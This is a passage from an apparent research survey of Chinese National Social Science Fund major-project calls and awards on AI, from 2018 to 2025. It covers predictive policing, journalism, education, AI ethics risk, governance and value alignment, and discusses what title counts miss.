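Chen Yongsheng (2024), in *大数据预测警务的运作机理、风险与法律规制*, focuses on errors in predictive policing. The data may be inaccurate, incomplete or out of date, and the algorithm may discriminate in ways that are hard to correct. Chen proposes rules for collecting and processing data, a formal and independent-minded review of algorithms, and limits on setting up and using the systems. The Ministry of Justice funded Chen's work. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, proposes a right to refuse automated decisions by any government regulator, along with audits and human checks. Drivers with small fines already have a similar option, to leave the app and go to an officer, but Yu doesn't turn this into a general right.

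The 2019 round funded some research on data risks under a project title that doesn't mention AI. Liu Shaoyu (2023) acknowledges award 19ZDA163, for a project on types of administrative lawsuit, in *数字政府建设中个人信息保护的风险规制路径*. Liu proposes that the government assess and control the risks of its use of personal data, with independent regulators among the possible safeguards.

### AI in newsrooms

Topic 343, on the present use and future direction of AI in Chinese journalism, has no confirmed winner either, and no known publication acknowledges it. No survey or interview results can therefore be attributed to it, nor any position on recommendation algorithms or on who is responsible for what they promote. It also has no established link to any law or official guidance.

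In 2019, research on AI in newsrooms could not have covered today's generative systems. Chen and Wu study how these systems become part of China's mainstream media in *Communication Mechanism of Intelligent Multi-platform Content Production*. They argue that the media must change their organizations as well as their tools, and that earlier research has not explained this process well. Their article has no known connection to the award.

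### AI and the future of education

Gu Xiaoqing of East China Normal University has finished the 800,000-yuan project on topic 371, according to XJTLU. Gu Xiaoqing and Li Shijin (2022) summarize its findings in *Artificial Intelligence Promotes the Development of Future Education*, which acknowledges the award and confirms its code as 19ZDA364.

Gu and Li identify five areas in which AI matters for education. AI makes training innovative people harder and more urgent, allows personalised teaching on a large scale, changes ideas about what knowledge is, supports teachers' development and transforms the education system as a whole. They expect technology first to support education, then to bring innovation to it and finally to reshape it. They recommend studying this process by combining research on how people learn, historical research, and analysis of technology, education and society as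 one complex system.

These findings mostly set out an agenda rather than report results. Gu and Li's summary includes no measured effects on pupils' learning or teachers' workload, so a school couldn't use it to decide whether a particular system is worth buying.

A series of books with the same title as the project develops most of these themes, with separate volumes on learning design, knowledge, teachers and the education system. The first volume, *奔赴零点革命* (2026), is probably connected to the project, given the shared title and themes, but it isn't counted as project output because it has no known acknowledgment of the award. It describes uses of AI such as marking homework from images and assessing pronunciation in oral tests. It mainly argues that machines now produce knowledge faster than schools can pass it on, including "dark knowledge" that people can't express or even perceive,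 such as the basis for a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go. The book concludes that schools should spend less effort on memorization and more on teaching pupils to ask good questions.

The book also treats imagination and creativity as abilities that machines lack, a claim as outdated as Wang Shuixing's about creative work. Pupils may still need to learn to ask good questions, but not because only people can ask them.

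Yuan Zhenguo writes in the preface to the series that AI should improve teaching without replacing teachers, and develop pupils' potential without controlling their learning. Yuan also wants it to promote fairness in education and fit China's socialist path. Few people would object to these aims, but they don't cover what a school should do when software marks a pupil unfairly, or who may see the data it collects. Yu's proposals for traffic fines are much more specific about notice, evidence and appeal, and a pupil with a wrong grade needs similar protections.

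Gu's team addressed risk more directly in a 2021 article by Li Shijin, Hu Yiling and Gu on the causes of risks from AI in education and possible responses. Li and Gu published another article that year on what influences schoolteachers' acceptance of AI. It is unconfirmed whether the award funded either article. No link has been established between Gu's project and any education law, standard or official advice, although Yuan recommends the series to policymakers.

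## AI ethics, algorithms and regulation in other rounds of the fund

The regulation of AI had appeared in a major-project title before 2019, but only in relation to journalism. The Office's list of topics for 2018, *2018年度国家社科基金重大项目招标选题研究方向* (2018), has 364 entries, and topic 307 is "news ethics and regulations in the age of AI". The only other title on the list that names AI is a linguistics topic on collecting the language of people with mental disorders for use in brain science and AI.

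Legal scholars willing to write about data had more choice in 2018. Topic 104 was a plan for big data legislation, topic 105 covered the protection of personal data and people's rights over it, and topic 107 dealt with the difficulties of using modern technology in judicial reform. These subjects overlap with AI regulation, because a rule on who may collect personal data also limits the systems that learn from it. But data rules don't solve every problem, since a court could use lawfully collected records to build a program that recommends harsher sentences for one group.

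The 2018 list may also help explain the 2019 one. If a team won topic 307, another topic on the ethics and law of AI in journalism would have had little chance a year later, because the Office has a rule against duplicating existing major projects. The 2019 journalism topic is about how the industry uses AI, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The table below gives the number of titles naming AI in each regular call from 2018 to 2023, based on the Office's topic lists.

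| Year | Topics in the call | Titles naming AI | Titles closest to AI ethics or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 364 | 2 | News ethics and regulations in the age of AI |
| 2019 | 371 | 6 | Building the rule of law in policing against the background of big data and AI |
| 2020 | 342 | 4 | Preventing the ethical risks of AI |
| 2021 | 335 | 2 | Philosophical research on responsible AI and its practice; norms for AI technology aimed at minors |
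| 2022 | 343 | 4 | Social effects of commercial AI and a system for governing it |
| 2023 | 317 | 7 | Social effects of disruptive uses of AI and information governance; effects of AI on manufacturing and a system for governing them |

The Office arranges its topics roughly by discipline, and only the 2019 policing topic mentions AI among the law topics in these six calls. In the other years, law titles on technology refer to big data, the internet or the digital economy. Topic 154 of 2020, for example, is about the legal governance of digital society and changes in legislation. A team could study algorithms under such a title.

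### The Fourth Plenum round

In late 2019 the Office also opened a separate competition for major projects on the decisions of the Fourth Plenum, a full meeting of the Party's 19th Central Committee held that October on China's political system and governance. In the list circulated by the Beijing Institute of Technology, none of the round's 100 research directions mentions AI, algorithms or big data. The closest are number 40, on building digital government, and number 61, on a comprehensive system for governing the internet. Number 35, on reforming how agencies enforce administrative law, could also have covered automated penalties of the kind Yu Lingyun studies.

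In this round, however, the Office published only broad directions, and bidders had to write their own narrower titles. A team could therefore bid under "digital government" with a project on rules for officials who use AI. If it won, AI would appear in the project's title but not in the call. The regular 2019 call didn't allow this. The list of directions alone can't rule out an award on government use of AI.

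Projects from this round are easy to mistake for 2019 awards. Both competitions funded "major projects of the National Social Science Fund", usually with grants of the same size, and their dates were close. Northwest A&F University sent out the Fourth Plenum call on 12 November 2019, ten days before the Office posted the proposed winners of the regular round. But the online application system didn't open until 20 December. Northwest A&F's deadline for its researchers' bids was 31 December, and Yangzhou University's was 3 January 2020. The Office still had to review the bids after that, so the awards belong to 2020, even if a researcher's CV gives the year of the call.

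The Office expected Fourth Plenum teams to finish in two to three years, compared with about five in the regular round. It also barred anyone already leading a major project from leading a Fourth Plenum bid, which excluded the chief experts who had just won 2019 awards. An award code that begins with 19ZDA is the most reliable sign that a project comes from the regular 2019 round.

### Ethical risk and responsible AI

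AI ethics became the main subject of a topic with topic 40 of the 2020 call, "research on preventing the ethical risks of AI". It is listed with the ethics topics under philosophy. The other three AI titles that year are about logic, economic growth and using machines to read Dongba, a script of the Naxi people in south-west China.

The award for topic 40 is very probably 20&ZD041. A 2024 Chinese article on the ethics review of AI acknowledges a 2020 major project with that code, and no neighbouring topic fits the article's subject as closely. The likely chief expert is Du Yanyong, a philosopher at Tongji University in Shanghai. Du (2022), in *An Analysis of Fundamental Issues in the Research of Artificial Intelligence Ethical Risk Prevention*, uses almost the same words as the Office's title and sets out a programme for the whole field.

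Du argues that research on preventing ethical risk is still at an early stage and will take a long time, but matters a great deal to society. Du sets three goals for it: to clarify what the ethical risks are, to take flexible and effective measures against them, and to give ethical support to the development of AI.

The category of ethical risk needs work because a system can raise ethical questions without having a technical fault. When a self-driving car fails to brake, the fault is technical, and engineers and victims will agree that something went wrong. But there may be no technical fault if a hiring program rejects most applicants over fifty exactly as its owner intended. Whether those rejections are an ethical risk, and how serious they are, depends on what employers owe to applicants.

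Du's four priorities for researchers are to broaden the field's theoretical basis, evaluate ethical risks, build ethical requirements into the design of AI systems, and solve the "core" risks. In the hiring example, evaluation would include finding out how often the program rejects older applicants and how this harms them. Ethical design would mean dealing with the problem before the company uses the program, perhaps by removing information that reveals age and then checking whether the results change.

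One objection to this programme is that people can't evaluate ethical risks the way an engineer evaluates the risk of a flood, by multiplying its probability by the damage it would do. Two people can agree on how often a camera will recognize a passer-by but disagree about whether recognition harms that person, and more data won't settle their disagreement. Du's first task partly answers this objection, because better theory could at least make the standards of harm explicit and show where a disagreement comes from. Regulators would still have to choose between the standards, and Du's programme would be more useful to them if it included a procedure for choosing.

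The third goal, ethical support for the development of AI, can mean helping engineers avoid mistakes that would later discredit their work. But a researcher who sets out to support development may find it hard to conclude that a particular system shouldn't exist. The programme needs to allow that conclusion, since refusing to build a system is sometimes the most effective way to prevent a risk.

The 2024 article finds weaknesses in current ethics review and recommends more specific measures: researchers should review their own work more strictly, colleagues should review one another's work better, and institutions should do more of the reviewing. Institutional review is probably the most important of these for serious risks, because developers and their close colleagues often want the same project to succeed. But a university committee can't do much about a system that a private company builds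 outside the university.

The following year's call included topic 55, "philosophical research on responsible AI and its practice". Shanghai University (2022) names Yan Kunru as chief expert and reports that the team held its opening meeting, at which outside specialists assess a project's plan, on 25 September 2022. The university's School of Marxism helped organize the meeting, and the university's Party secretary, Cheng Danhong, spoke. Shanghai University is probably also the home of the 2019 project on Marxist philosophy and AI, so it seems to have won major grants on AI in two of three successive regular rounds. If Yan's project takes the usual five years or so, its final results are due around 2026 or 2027.

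Topic 319 of the same call, on norms for AI technology aimed at minors, is closer to regulation. The Chinese word for norms (规范) can include technical standards and ethical codes as well as legal rules. Topic 319 is the first title in these calls on norms for AI technology itself, since the 2018 topic was limited to journalism.

### From governance to legislation

In 2022 the Office began using the word "governance" for AI in the titles of its regular calls. It opened that year's round on 5 September, according to its *2022年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2022). Topic 121 in *2022年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标选题* (2022) covers the social effects of commercial AI and a system for governing it. It is broader than the 2019 policing topic because it includes what companies do to customers and workers. Of two other topics, one concerns AI's effects on social class and the other concerns "human-centred" AI in information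 services.

The word "algorithm" also first appeared that year, in topic 323, on how to guide "algorithmic culture" while building a "new form of human civilization". The latter is a Party phrase for China's own path of development. The title refers to guiding a culture rather than regulating algorithms, which suggests research on how recommendation systems influence what people read and value and how the state could steer that influence. It doesn't mention a user's right to an explanation or a company's duty to correct a mistake, although a team could include both.

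*2023年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标选题* (2023) lists seven topics with AI in their titles, the most in any regular call from 2018 to 2023. Topic 71 includes governance for manufacturing, and topic 185 includes governance for "disruptive" uses of AI. Topic 177 is about a Chinese theory of communication by algorithm, and topic 67, which doesn't name AI, is about industries driven by algorithms. Topic 70 is about whether Marx's labour theory of value holds when machines do the work, a question that also concerned Wang Shuixing.

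Two more of the seven deal with competition between states. Topic 313 is about how AI changes the national power of major countries, and topic 314 is about the contest over cross-border data and how China should respond. None of the AI titles in the earlier calls was mainly about rivalry between states. The Office was therefore paying more attention to AI as a source of national strength while also funding work on governance. Research on either subject might reach conclusions that conflict with the aims of the other. Strict limits on data transfers, for example, could protect citizens' privacy but make it harder for Chinese companies to compete abroad.

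The Office's *2025年国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2025), dated 26 May, offers 315 topics. The first thirty titles in *2025年国家社科基金重大项目招标选题* (2025) include three on AI, all in philosophy: the ethics of intellectual property as AI changes technology, the aesthetics of AI-produced content, and the value alignment of generative AI. Value alignment is one of the central problems of AI safety, and Jin Shaoxiong and Liu Chao approach it through psychology.

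Value alignment leaves open whose values an AI system should follow. A chatbot's users, the company that makes it and the government that regulates it may all want different things. The 2025 call requires research to keep to the correct "political direction" and "value orientation", so a winning team would probably have to include official socialist values in its answer. The team could still do useful technical or philosophical work, since a method for making a system follow one set of values may work for another. But the requirement could make it hard for the team to ask whether users should be able to reject the official values.

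The clearest title on AI law comes from another special round. In December 2025 the Office invited bids on the decisions of the Fourth Plenum of the 20th Central Committee. Topic 26 of the 124 is "strengthening the legal system and ethical norms for AI governance", and topic 25 is about using AI to change how scientists do research. The 2019 round on the previous Central Committee's Fourth Plenum had no AI title among its 100 directions.

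Topic 26 is the first confirmed call title that combines AI governance and law. No title in the regular calls from 2018 to 2023 mentions "algorithmic governance" or AI legislation. An earlier project on AI legislation may still exist, because the regular topics of 2024 and 2026 are unconfirmed and projects awarded in special rounds can have titles that differ from the call.

### What a count by title can miss

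Major projects make up only a small part of the fund's spending on AI research. Wuhan University Library counted 232 projects, of which 16 were major, 14 key, 144 general and 58 youth projects, a category for younger scholars. The count leaves out the major awards of 2021, including Yan's project and any award on norms for minors.

The library found that the number of projects rose steadily, then sharply in 2020. The regular major calls had four AI titles in 2020, down from six in 2019, so most of the increase probably came from smaller grants. The calls of 2018 to 2020 also contain only twelve titles that name AI, while the library counted sixteen major projects. The difference could come from 2017, from special rounds, or from a search that included related terms.

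Zhejiang University (2025) won several of the fund's smaller grants that year, including one on the difficulty of explaining AI used in courts, one on the legal governance of deepfakes, and one on testing the reliability of large language models in social science. Only the first has "artificial intelligence" in its title, so a search for that term would miss the deepfake project, even though it is about regulating uses of AI.

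A count of AI titles can also include projects that are not about controlling AI, such as the 2020 project on reading Dongba and a 2022 topic on using AI to aim China's international communication at particular audiences. Two calls with the same number of AI titles could also lead to different numbers of projects, because the number of awards per topic has changed. The Office planned one award for each topic in 2023, according to its *2023年度国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2023), and one or two for most topics in 2025.

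Some research on risk falls outside the regular calls. *2022年度国家社科基金教育学重大招标和重点课题指南* (2022), the guide for the fund's separate education programme, lists "the ethics and limits of AI in educational settings" as a key topic, not one of the ten major ones. Peking University's *Major Project of National Social Science Fund* (2023) lists a major project at the School of International Studies, 22VMG038, in the field of AI, military security and risk. No topic in the 2022 call is about the military use of AI, and the letters in the project's code match neither the regular awards of 2019 nor the 2020 ethics project. The project probably came from another competition, so a count of AI titles in the regular call would miss it.
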